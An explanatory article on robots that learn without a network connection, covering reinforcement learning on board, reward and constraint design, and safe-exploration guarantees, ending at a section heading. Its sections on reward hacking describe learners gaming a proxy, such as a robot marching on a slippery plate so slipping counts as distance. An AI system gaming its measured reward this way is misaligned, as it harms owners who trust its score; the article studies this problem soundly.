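# Robots that learn without a network connection: how their objectives are set and how they are kept safe

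## How a robot controller learns without a network

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to write nearly all of it by hand. Many newer controllers contain a neural network that learned its behaviour through training, but developers still typically finish the controller in a laboratory, copy it onto the robot and leave it unchanged. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe this as the normal state of the field in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that change after delivery. They criticise the practice because a robot's surroundings and tasks change over years of service, and its body wears.

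The alternative is a controller that keeps improving from the robot's own experience. This is harder in an isolated system, a robot that works for a long period with no network link to servers, updates or supervisors.

A hypothetical four-legged robot inspects pumps in a mine. Every shift it leaves a charging dock, walks a few hundred metres of tunnel, photographs the pump gauges and walks back. Rock blocks the radio signal. The floor is wet one week and covered in gravel the next, and one of the robot's knees is slowly wearing out. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a closely related real system, CogRun, with which a four-legged robot learned to cross about 30 metres of forest. All the sensing, learning and control ran on a small computer on the robot, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, and the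 design needs no wireless link.

### One turn of the learning cycle

Most such systems use reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards actions that score well. For the mine robot, each cycle has seven steps: sense, act, score, store, update, test and adopt.

A robot reduces the data from its cameras, joint sensors and motion sensors to a list of numbers. CogRun's list has 36 entries. Twelve describe the state of the body, which the robot updates 500 times a second, and 24 summarise what it sees, which it updates 100 times a second. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps this list to an action. In CogRun's navigation task, the action is three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), which the policy outputs 20 times a second. A separate low-level controller works out the leg movements,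 so the policy doesn't have to learn how to stand up.

If the mine robot always took the action that currently looks best, it would never find out that the left side of the tunnel is drier. A learning controller therefore varies its actions somewhat at random, which researchers call exploration. Exploration uses only computing time in a simulator, but in a tunnel it drains the battery and sometimes makes the robot fall.

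The designers fix a reward function, a formula that turns the outcome of each action into one number. CogRun's reward function adds up five weighted terms, including distance to the goal and a penalty each time the safety module intervenes. An isolated robot must compute this number from its own sensors. In the mine, it has no ceiling-mounted tracking camera or human observer to confirm that it reached the goal, as it could have in a laboratory.

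The robot then stores what it sensed, what it did, what it sensed next, and the reward as one record in a replay buffer. CogRun's buffers hold up to a million records each, which at 20 a second is about 14 hours of walking. The robot can reuse these records, so one stumble on wet rock can feed many later updates. Other common training methods discard experience after each update. That works with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, but Cai and colleagues judge it impractical for long learning on a physical one. CogRun also keeps a separate buffer for moments when the safety module was in charge, and it draws on both buffers so that the robot can learn from examples of getting into trouble and of recovering from it.

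Updating is where the learning proper happens. CogRun uses an actor-critic method, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much reward will follow, in total, from taking a given action in a given situation. After each recorded step there is a slightly better-informed figure to compare that prediction with:

target = reward received + γ × (critic's prediction for the next situation)

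Suppose the critic predicted −10 for a step along the tunnel. The robot takes the step and receives a reward of −0.4, and the critic predicts −9.2 from the new position. With γ at 0.99, CogRun's setting, the target is −0.4 + 0.99 × (−9.2), or about −9.5. This is higher than −10, so the update adjusts the critic's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to move its prediction towards −9.5. The actor's weights then shift to favour the actions the critic now rates more highly. Repeating these updates over many batches of 256 records improves the policy, provided that the critic is roughly right.

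The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. At 20 steps a second and γ of 0.99, a reward five seconds ahead counts for a little over a third of its value, and a reward one minute ahead for less than a hundred-thousandth. A gait that saves time now but ruins a knee over a month therefore scores highly, unless the reward function penalises some early sign of the damage.

The remaining steps are testing a change and adopting it. Nguyen and colleagues separate a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts under a fixed policy, from a slow loop, lasting hours to months, in which it may commit a change to that policy. They place a check, called an update gate, between proposing a change and adopting it. The mine robot could run this check at its dock. It would feed the same recording of a stretch of tunnel to the old and new policies, walk a short test strip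 with each, and return to the old weights if it stumbled more with the new ones. The recording can show only what the new policy would have commanded, not what would have happened next, so most of the evidence would come from the test strip.

Cai and colleagues describe no such gate. CogRun's weights change during operation, and a backup controller protects the robot. This fixed program runs 200 times a second on a different processor and takes over when the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or its body height strays more than 15 centimetres from its normal 30 centimetres. The backup controller handles dangerous actions, but it cannot reject a policy that has become slow or wasteful while staying within these limits, as a gate could.

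### Four things that can change

If the mine robot returns from a wet week walking better than before, the improvement could have at least four causes.

A robot that learns without a network may change a few controller parameters, such as how high it lifts its feet, or which of several ready-made policies it uses. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the second approach. The researchers trained several policies in advance, and an algorithm keeps a running score for each, usually picks the one with the highest score and occasionally retries the others. In trials on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, one of the policies took shorter steps on a ramp and failed to climb it 30% of the time, so the choice of policy matters. These changes are easy to test because the designers can try every option before delivery.

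Alternatively, the neural network's weights may have changed. CogRun's layer sizes imply that its actor has about 184,000 of them. Nobody can list the possible outcomes of changing these weights in advance, and an update that helps on wet rock may make the robot worse on gravel, where it already did well. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

Stored experience can also change behaviour without changing the weights. CogRun blends the actor's proposed action with an average of actions that the safety module took in similar moments, and memory's share of the blend rises towards 100% as the robot nears its safety limits. A new record can therefore affect the next step before the weights are updated.

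Finally, the robot may have revised a model of its own dynamics (how its body responds to commands). *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes something close to this on a Unitree B1 robot with an arm on its back. A small module estimates how the robot's dynamics differ from the standard case and passes the estimate to a policy whose weights stay fixed. A heavier battery or a stiff knee would change this estimate. Whether this is learning depends on the definition. Nguyen and colleagues count a change as learning only if it comes from the robot's experience, happens on the robot's own initiative and lasts. An estimate that the robot recomputes from moment to moment probably fails the last condition, but a corrected body model saved to disk would meet it.

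### Running a policy is not learning one

Learning without the cloud is a much stronger claim than running without it, though the two claims are often made together. On-board learning requires keeping both the data and the computation that changes the policy on the robot. Running a frozen policy, one that no longer changes, requires very little computing power. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), a Unitree B1 opens doors, crawls under obstacles and digs, with its policy running 100 times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports running a policy up to 400 times a second on a Jetson Nano without using the graphics chip. Both policies were trained in simulation.

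A robot can also adapt to its surroundings without learning. NEPM's *How some AI researchers skip big data centers by thinking small* (2026) describes Ava, a wheeled robot at Tufts University that needs no internet connection. When Ava met a desk that was not on its map, it stopped and found a way round within seconds. Ava replanned its route, but nothing in the report suggests that it would plan better next time.

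Training a controller takes far more computation than running it. To choose an action, the computer pushes one list of numbers through one network once. To make one update at CogRun's batch size, it pushes 256 stored moments through two networks, then works backwards through them to find how much each weight contributed to the error. One update takes many hundreds of times the arithmetic of one action, and training needs a great many updates. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training took five to six hours on a workstation graphics card, while the finished controller ran about 330 times a second in simulation on a less powerful card.

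CogRun can learn on a 30-watt computer largely because its networks are tiny. In *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain*, Han and Sengupta (2026) instead replace the backward pass with a rule that adjusts each connection using only nearby activity. They see this as a potential way to learn within a robot's power budget.

### What large models cost on board

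Much of current robotics has moved in the opposite direction, towards models with billions of weights. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and UC Berkeley, examines how well such models run on a robot's own hardware. Microsoft's research blog presented the study in September 2026 as *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*.

The team used a $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper, a $2,000 wheeled base, and a pair of $300 arms. The robots were given four kinds of work: building a labelled map, answering questions about a room, avoiding an unmapped obstacle, and passing a roll of tape from one arm to the other. The team ran a fifth model on recorded video only. Each job ran on Nvidia's Jetson boards for robots and, for comparison, on an A100, a data-centre chip that the robots reached over a fast link with a round-trip delay under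 15 milliseconds. The team repeated each task 20 times.

| | Remote A100 | Jetson Thor (128 GB) | Jetson AGX Orin (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a map from 30 seconds of video | reference | 59% longer | 383% longer |
| Answering a question about the room | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
| Delay before each batch of arm movements | about 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms |
| Successful tape handovers | 80% | 80% | 30% |

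The widely repeated 383% figure means nearly five times as long, but the handover result seems more telling. On the Orin, the arms used up their queued movements before the next batch arrived, so they moved in jerks and fumbled the tape. Obstacle avoidance, a much less demanding task, succeeded every time on both boards, and its success rate fell to 70% only on the 8 GB Orin Nano. Running all the models together, except the video-only one, takes about 50 GB of memory, more than the Orin has. Pohland and colleagues estimate that the larger boards drain a robot's battery several hours sooner.

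These figures are for running models, not training them, so they are best read as minimums for a robot that learns. The team had adapted the arm model, π0.5, to the tape task beforehand and did not time that step. π0.5 has about 3.6 billion weights, roughly 20,000 times as many as CogRun's actor. Ordinary training at full precision stores four numbers for each weight, which takes about 58 GB before any data. A robot could train only a small part of such a model, or use a smaller one. Compression is also reducing the hardware needed to run these models. In December 2026 the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing released a compressed π0.5. Menow's *Ash fait tourner une IA de robot sans cloud* reports that, by the firm's own measurements, it makes about four decisions a second on an 8 GB board.

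The study supports moving computation off the robot, a service Microsoft sells. But the measurements look fair, and the team acknowledges that no single arrangement is best everywhere. The mine robot has to do its computing onboard, but unlike a warehouse robot, it can walk slowly while its computer finishes its calculations.

### What isolation takes away and what it spares

A robot without a network connection loses access to shared data as well as to large computers. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI*, the training of Rho-alpha, a Microsoft model that controls two-armed robots, combines practice in cloud simulation with demonstrations from commercial and open datasets. During use, human operators can also take over by remote control and correct it, which gives the system more to learn from. The mine robot can learn only from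 what happens in its own tunnel, so even if a hundred similar robots have already fallen on the same kind of wet steel plate, it has to fall on one itself to learn about the hazard.

A robot that learns without a network avoids the failures a network can cause. When Pohland and colleagues added an irregular delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way between the robot arms and a nearby desktop machine, handover success fell from 80% to 70%. That is a small gap for tests of this size, but obstacle avoidance also fell, from 100% to 80%. The arms also needed about 100 megabits per second of network capacity for their video. A robot that doesn't depend on a link isn't interrupted when the link drops. An intruder also can't reach it remotely, although someone with physical access might still connect a laptop at its charging dock.

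The person at the other end of the connection is the hardest part to replace. Nobody can press a stop button from the surface, so the robot has to carry whatever stops it. Nor can anyone send a patch to fix a software fault. If the designers weighted the reward function badly, the robot will keep learning from it until someone walks down the tunnel and changes it.

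## How efficiency and other aims are written as an objective

The mine's owner wants the robot to inspect the pumps efficiently. Before the robot can learn to do that, its designers have to replace "efficiently" with a number the robot can compute from its own sensors. Several numbers could measure efficiency, and the robot would learn to behave differently depending on which one the designers chose.

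### What a robot can measure about itself

| Quantity | Definition | What the robot needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | energy used per second, in watts | battery voltage and current |
| Energy per metre | power divided by speed | the same, plus distance travelled |
| Cost of transport | E/(mgd): energy divided by weight (mass times gravity) times distance | the same, plus its own mass and load |
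| Cycle time | seconds from leaving the dock to returning with the photographs | a clock and a test for "finished" |
| Accuracy | gap between where the robot or its tool ended up and where it should be | a reference independent of the sensor it steered by |
| Wear | loss of condition in joints, gears and feet | usually only indirect signs, such as motor temperature |

A robot can easily measure how much power it uses. Distance is harder to measure, because a legged robot underground has to estimate it from its joints, motion sensors and cameras, and a foot that slips backwards on wet rock can count as progress. Accuracy is harder still. If a fall knocks the camera two degrees out of line, the robot's aim and its check on that aim shift together, so the check misses the error. Wear builds up over weeks, far too slowly to score a time step that lasts a twentieth of a second.

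Researchers also use the same name for different quantities. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano, 2025) reports a "cost of transport" equal to the positive mechanical work of the joints divided by distance. This quantity isn't divided by weight, so the paper's figures can't be compared with E/(mgd) figures for a robot of another size.

### Three gaits and a price for time

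Suppose that a 15 kg robot has three gaits.

| Gait | Speed | Power | Energy per metre | Cost of transport | 400-metre round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m/s | 60 W | 120 J | 0.82 | 48 kJ, 800 s |
| B | 1.0 m/s | 100 W | 100 J | 0.68 | 40 kJ, 400 s |
| C | 1.5 m/s | 180 W | 120 J | 0.82 | 48 kJ, 267 s |

A reward for low power favours A, or standing still if the robot is allowed to, while a reward for low energy per metre favours B. Cost of transport gives the same ranking as energy per metre, because it is energy per metre divided by the robot's weight, which is fixed at about 147 newtons.

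If the pumps need checking quickly, the designers can put a price on time:

cost per metre = (power + price of a second) ÷ speed

If each second is counted as 90 J, the total is 180 J per metre for C, 190 for B and 300 for A, so C is the best choice. On the round trip, C uses 8,000 J more than B and gets back 133 seconds sooner, or about 60 J for each second saved. C is therefore better than B only when a second is counted as more than about 60 J. A is not the best choice at any value, because B is faster and uses less energy per metre.

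Part of this time penalty is energy the robot actually uses. If the wattages in the table covered only the motors, and the computer and sensors drew another 60 W, each second on the road would use an extra 60 J, and B and C would tie on total energy. A reward function that counted only the motors would rank B first. The rest of the penalty depends on how much the owner minds waiting, which no sensor can measure.

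### A reward function that produced gaits

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on a reward function with three terms:

reward = survival bonus − penalty for missing the target speed − 0.04 × mechanical power

Mechanical power is the sum, over the 12 motors, of each motor's torque times the speed of its joint. The team programmed no gait, but policies trained for 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 m/s learned to walk, trot and bounce respectively, and the feet landed in the same order when the team ran these policies on a real Unitree A1. All the training took place beforehand in simulation, and took 1.5 billion steps and about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. On the robot, a separate module estimated conditions such as load and friction, but the policies' weights stayed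 fixed.

Without the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet at a high frequency that could burn out real motors. Even with it, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground ended in unstable gaits, and the team got usable ones only by training on slightly uneven terrain. In simulation the learned walk used about a third of the energy per metre of a conventional controller (30.7 against 87.0), the trot about half (41.2 against 77.2), and the bounce nearly the same (90.7 against 93.9). The conventional controller was not designed to save energy, so part of this gap was to be expected. The designers also fixed the speeds. Energy per metre rose with speed, so the energy term would not have favoured trotting if the robot had set its own speed.

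This robot's reward weights make walking score higher than standing still. The survival bonus is 20 times the target speed, and the main penalty is 20 times the shortfall in speed, so a motionless robot scores almost zero. A trot at 0.9 m/s scores about 16.5, if the published energy figures are in joules. Standing still would beat that trot only if the energy weight were about 12 times larger. During training, the policy learned to stand still first and to walk later. Schperberg and colleagues warn that with a large energy weight, learning can get stuck at behaviour that ignores speed commands or avoids moving altogether.

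Torque times speed is also only an estimate of battery use. A motor holding up a bent leg produces torque at zero speed, so its mechanical power is zero, yet it draws current and heats up. Fu and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure the robot's consumption directly. A robot that meters its own battery can correct the total, although the meter won't show which joint wasted the energy.

Schperberg and colleagues used learning only to choose five settings of a footstep planner, such as step height and swing time. In simulation, at speeds up to 0.4 m/s, walking used 59% as much energy as trotting, but above that speed the walk became unstable. They also report that at low to medium speeds their planner used 50.4% less energy than a policy that controlled the joints directly. That policy is a weak baseline because its reward function had no energy term, yet it was slightly more efficient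 than their planner above 0.6 m/s.

### Weights, limits and priorities

Fu's reward function is a weighted sum, the usual way to combine aims. Each weight sets an exchange rate between aims, like the 60 J per second above. A designer who chooses a weight by trial and error may never notice that they have set such a rate.

Weighted sums can also miss useful options. Suppose the 15 kg robot has a fourth gait, D, which runs at 1.25 m/s and uses 115 J per metre. C scores better than D whenever the weight on time is above 37.5 J per second, and B scores better than D whenever it is below 75. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so none selects D. Yet if the robot can use at most 115 J per metre, D is the fastest gait within that limit.

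The alternative is to write the energy limit as a constraint, which the robot must respect even if breaking it would earn more reward. In *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020) used constraints in a computer search for robot designs. They required a speed above 1 m/s and a weight of at most 60 kg, among other limits. Their program discarded every simulated design that failed to meet them, but a robot learning in a tunnel can't undo a fall.

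For learning, the standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning: a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. Algorithms commonly solve it by maximising

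reward − λ × (cost − budget)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on the cost. When measured cost runs over budget, the algorithm raises λ. When it runs under, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero. The designer sets a limit, which is usually easier to justify than a weight, and the algorithm finds the weight.

With a budget of 115 J per metre and speed as the reward, λ settles at the value where B and C score equally. The robot then covers a quarter of its distance in B and three quarters in C. It averages exactly 115 J per metre and takes 0.75 seconds per metre, which is better than D's 0.8. It exceeds the budget for three quarters of the distance, which is allowed because the budget applies to the average. An average limit is fine for a battery that has to last a shift, but not for a knee that breaks the first time its torque goes too high. That kind of limit needs a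 safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state.

Designers can rank the aims instead of setting exchange rates between them. They might put not falling first, then finishing quickly, then saving energy, and let a lower aim decide only between options that tie on every higher one. Measured quantities almost never tie exactly, so a strict ranking of time over energy always picks C. Designers therefore add a tolerance, which, like an exchange rate, determines how much extra time the robot will accept to save energy. If any gait within 20% of the fastest time counts as a tie, the robot picks D, and if the tolerance is 50%, it picks B.

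The simplest option is a sparse success reward, which is 1 if the robot returns to its dock with readable photographs of every gauge and 0 otherwise. This rule leaves less room for error, but it ignores energy and wear, and the robot learns nothing from it until it first succeeds. An untrained policy moving at random would almost never complete a 400-metre round trip. Discounting makes this worse, because at CogRun's settings a reward 400 seconds ahead counts for almost nothing. Designers who want a sparse reward on a long task need a discount factor much closer to 1, shorter tasks, or extra rewards along the way.

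### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards of this kind, called shaping rewards, can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. If the mine robot earns a point for every metre it moves towards the dock and loses nothing for moving away, it can keep collecting points by moving back and forth without ever reaching the dock.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is free of this fault. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, such as minus the distance to the dock. For moving from *s* to *s′*, the robot then receives an extra reward of

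F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + γ²[γΦ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₂*)] = γ³Φ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₀*)

When the shaping rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. As the number of steps grows, the factor multiplying the last potential shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(*s₀*). This term depends on where the robot started, not on what it did, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change which policy is best. A robot can't collect extra reward by pacing back and forth, because what it gains by approaching a state with higher potential is subtracted when it moves away.

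The argument needs a potential that stays within bounds. If a trial stops after a fixed time, the leftover term doesn't vanish, so the designers have to set the potential of every final situation to zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. Fu's survival bonus is of this other kind. It is meant to change the best policy, because without it the robot could do better by falling over early to avoid further penalties. The theorem covers only the best policy, so a learner that stops short of it may learn a different policy with shaping than without.

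### Rewards written by language models

Much of reward function design is trial and error, and language models can do some of it. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 receives a task description and the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate and returns the training statistics to GPT-4, which uses them to write improved versions. The resulting rewards worked better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

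Eureka chose between candidate reward functions using a measure of success that people had already written for each task. The language model had to find a reward function that helps a policy learn, which is closer to reward shaping than to deciding what the owner wants. Each round also took many complete training runs in simulation, so Eureka is suited to use before a robot is delivered.

### When a higher score means worse behaviour

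A reward function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward while failing at what they wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy and a true reward function as hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. By this definition, low power is a hackable proxy for low energy per metre, since going from B to A lowers power but raises energy per metre.

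"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. Small changes in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the first plan is worth 2.5 and the second is worth 3.

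The main theorem is much less encouraging than these examples. If a robot can choose from all policies that pick actions with adjustable probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every pair of situation and action, of the reward for that pair times how often the policy reaches it, with later visits counted for less. The proof uses these frequencies as coordinates, so each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction in which the score rises. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one score and lowers the other. Policies with adjustable probabilities fill a solid region, so there is room for such a step between two of them.

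This theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that every situation can be reached, and that rewards depend only on the current situation and action. It still applies if the robot is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best score, or to nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets still fills a solid region.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for any finite list of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. (A 2026 paper added a condition they had overlooked, that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line.) This result favours robots that choose between a few ready-made policies over robots that change network weights. But the theorem shows only that a good proxy exists. For the robot with three gaits, low power is still a hackable proxy for energy per metre.

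A hackable proxy reward won't necessarily be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that no learning process would ever find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. This pattern is worrying for an isolated robot because people would decide to leave it alone after a first week of good results.

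Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan reject the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For the mine robot, the natural reference is the policy it had on delivery, so the test is whether learning has made it do worse on the true reward than it did with that policy.

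A measure that correlates with the real aim under the old policy may not do so under a new one. Suppose a robot's distance estimate is accurate everywhere except on one wet steel plate, where slipping feet register as forward movement. The old policy spends a thousandth of its time there, so the average error is tiny. A new policy that optimises measured energy per metre could stay on the plate and march on the spot, because the slipping would count as distance. Learned reward models, which estimate success from images, can fail in the same way if they are accurate on their training data but wrong in the situations a new policy reaches.

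*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that the best policy for its corrected reward function performs no worse than the reference policy. But the correction depends on feedback, and nobody is available to give the mine robot feedback.

### Planning with an imperfect model

A robot can also go wrong with a perfect reward function. Some robots plan by predicting the results of their actions with a world model, a learned model of how the body and surroundings respond. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, extends the idea of hackability to such models. For a fixed reward function, two models are exploitable if one ranks policy π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. For example, if the robot's model wrongly predicts good grip on a wet steel plate, it ranks the short route over the plate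 above the longer dry one.

The paper proves that, on any solid region of policies, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof again assumes finitely many situations and actions and a discount factor below 1. For a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward function do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

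The paper's positive result comes from ignoring small mistakes. Let ε be the largest disagreement the designers will tolerate: no pair of policies may exist that the model and reality rank in opposite orders, each by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, the most by which it misjudges the probability of any outcome in any situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the robot looks ahead, is at most

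H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

The paper calls H the safe horizon. When ε is 1, the reward for one perfect step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is off by at most one percentage point is then safe for 11 steps, or about half a second at 20 steps a second. A robot that planned with CogRun's discount factor of 0.99 would look ahead about 100 steps, which would be safe only if the model's error stayed below roughly one part in 10,000 everywhere.

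The model's error has to be small even in the worst situation, including situations the robot has never visited, so a robot in a tunnel cannot check that it is. The measure also suits physical movement badly. If the model predicts a definite landing spot for a foot and the foot lands a millimetre away, the two outcomes count as different, δ is 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. A coarser description of position would hide the millimetre, but the designers would have to choose how coarse. The formula gives a worst-case limit, and actual mistakes may be much smaller. I would mainly take from it that planning further ahead requires a much more accurate model, about four times as accurate for twice the horizon.

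### Limits, restraint and doubt

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the policies a robot can reach, limit how hard it optimises, or stop relying on reward maximisation. Constraints are the most familiar restriction. The theorem still applies under them, because the policies that respect a torque limit with some room to spare still fill a solid region. But constraints do limit the damage. A robot that games its distance estimate while staying within torque and speed limits wastes a shift, but probably won't damage its knees.

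Limited optimisation means accepting a good score without chasing the best one. One version is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the options that a trusted policy would produce. An outcome that is rare under the trusted policy can then become at most ten times as likely, but the gain is also smaller than with full optimisation. Stopping early could also work, since the true reward often rises before it falls, but somebody has to know when to stop, and the proxy can't show this because it keeps rising.

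Inverse reward design goes further and treats the written reward function as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those environments)

Here β reflects how competent the designers are. The robot uses the formula to infer a range of true rewards the designers could have meant. If their test environments contained only grass and dirt, a reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot should treat both as equally likely. It then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes round the lava.

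The team tested this in a simulated grid world whose training map had no lava and whose test map was 5% lava. Robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no sensor category for lava. The problem was much harder for every method when a classifier first assigned each square a known terrain type, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

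These robots operated on small maps with simple reward functions, and the method has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is a heavy load for a robot's own computer. It also makes the robot cautious about everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect the key to solving this to be asking the designer follow-up questions. An isolated robot can't ask, so if the mine's owner lays a new steel walkway that shortens the route, the robot may avoid it for months.

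Designers can answer some of the questions in advance. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the method combines these as evidence about a single true reward function. For the mine robot, designers could write separate functions for dry rock, gravel and steel before the robot goes underground.

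## What theory guarantees while a machine learns

Even with a well-chosen reward function, the mine robot has to try actions whose results it can't fully predict, and one bad trial could end its service. Several methods provably limit such harm during learning. Each proof depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and in an isolated system nobody is there to notice when an assumption stops being true.

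### A wall and a wet floor

Suppose the robot walks towards a wall at 1.5 m/s. On dry rock it can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 2.25 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.56 m

A simple safety filter could let the learned policy control the robot until the wall is 0.56 metres away, then brake as hard as possible. This formula proves that a robot going no faster than 1.5 m/s won't hit the wall, however bad the policy is.

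Now a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s². The robot needs 1.13 metres, but the filter still trusts 0.56. The robot reaches the wall at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.5625) ≈ 1.06 m/s

Braking at half strength removes half the energy of motion and leaves 71% of the speed. Even if the braking is only 10% weaker than the filter assumes, the robot hits the wall at 0.47 m/s, nearly a third of its original speed.

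The designers could assume 1 m/s² from the start. The robot would then be safe on both floors, but it would have to slow down earlier even on dry rock.

### Limits on expected cost

The usual algorithm for a constrained Markov decision process increases its penalty weight only after the robot has exceeded the constraint limit, so the policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit only once learning has converged. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that computes a new penalty weight at every update, with the aim of keeping each intermediate policy close to the limit as well.

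The robot first runs its current policy and records rewards and costs. From these records, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the network's weights would alter both. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

estimated expected cost of the new policy ≤ limit

average divergence between the new and old policies ≤ δ

The divergence measures how differently the two policies choose actions. Without the second condition, the estimates would be unreliable, because all the records come from the old policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the estimates as matching the true values and their slopes at the current policy, so they may be wrong further away from it. Finally, the algorithm checks the change against the records and shrinks it if the estimated cost is too high. If no permitted change meets the limit, the algorithm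 makes one that only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

expected cost ≤ limit + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any situation, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. This guarantee can be extremely weak. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 × ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

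In experiments, the method did much better than the bound requires. The agents, all simulated, were a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and their tasks included running in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The method held the cost close to its limit. The older method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, sometimes exceeded the limit, for example when the ant first learned to run. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5, it learned to avoid cost but never earned a reward.

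*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, points out that a limit on expected cost can still permit individual violations. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, the mine robot is allowed an average of one collision per hundred trips. A gentle touch and a crash at 1.06 m/s count the same unless the designers wrote a cost function that assigns them different costs. The robot also has to experience some violations to learn what they cost.

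### A trusted controller in reserve

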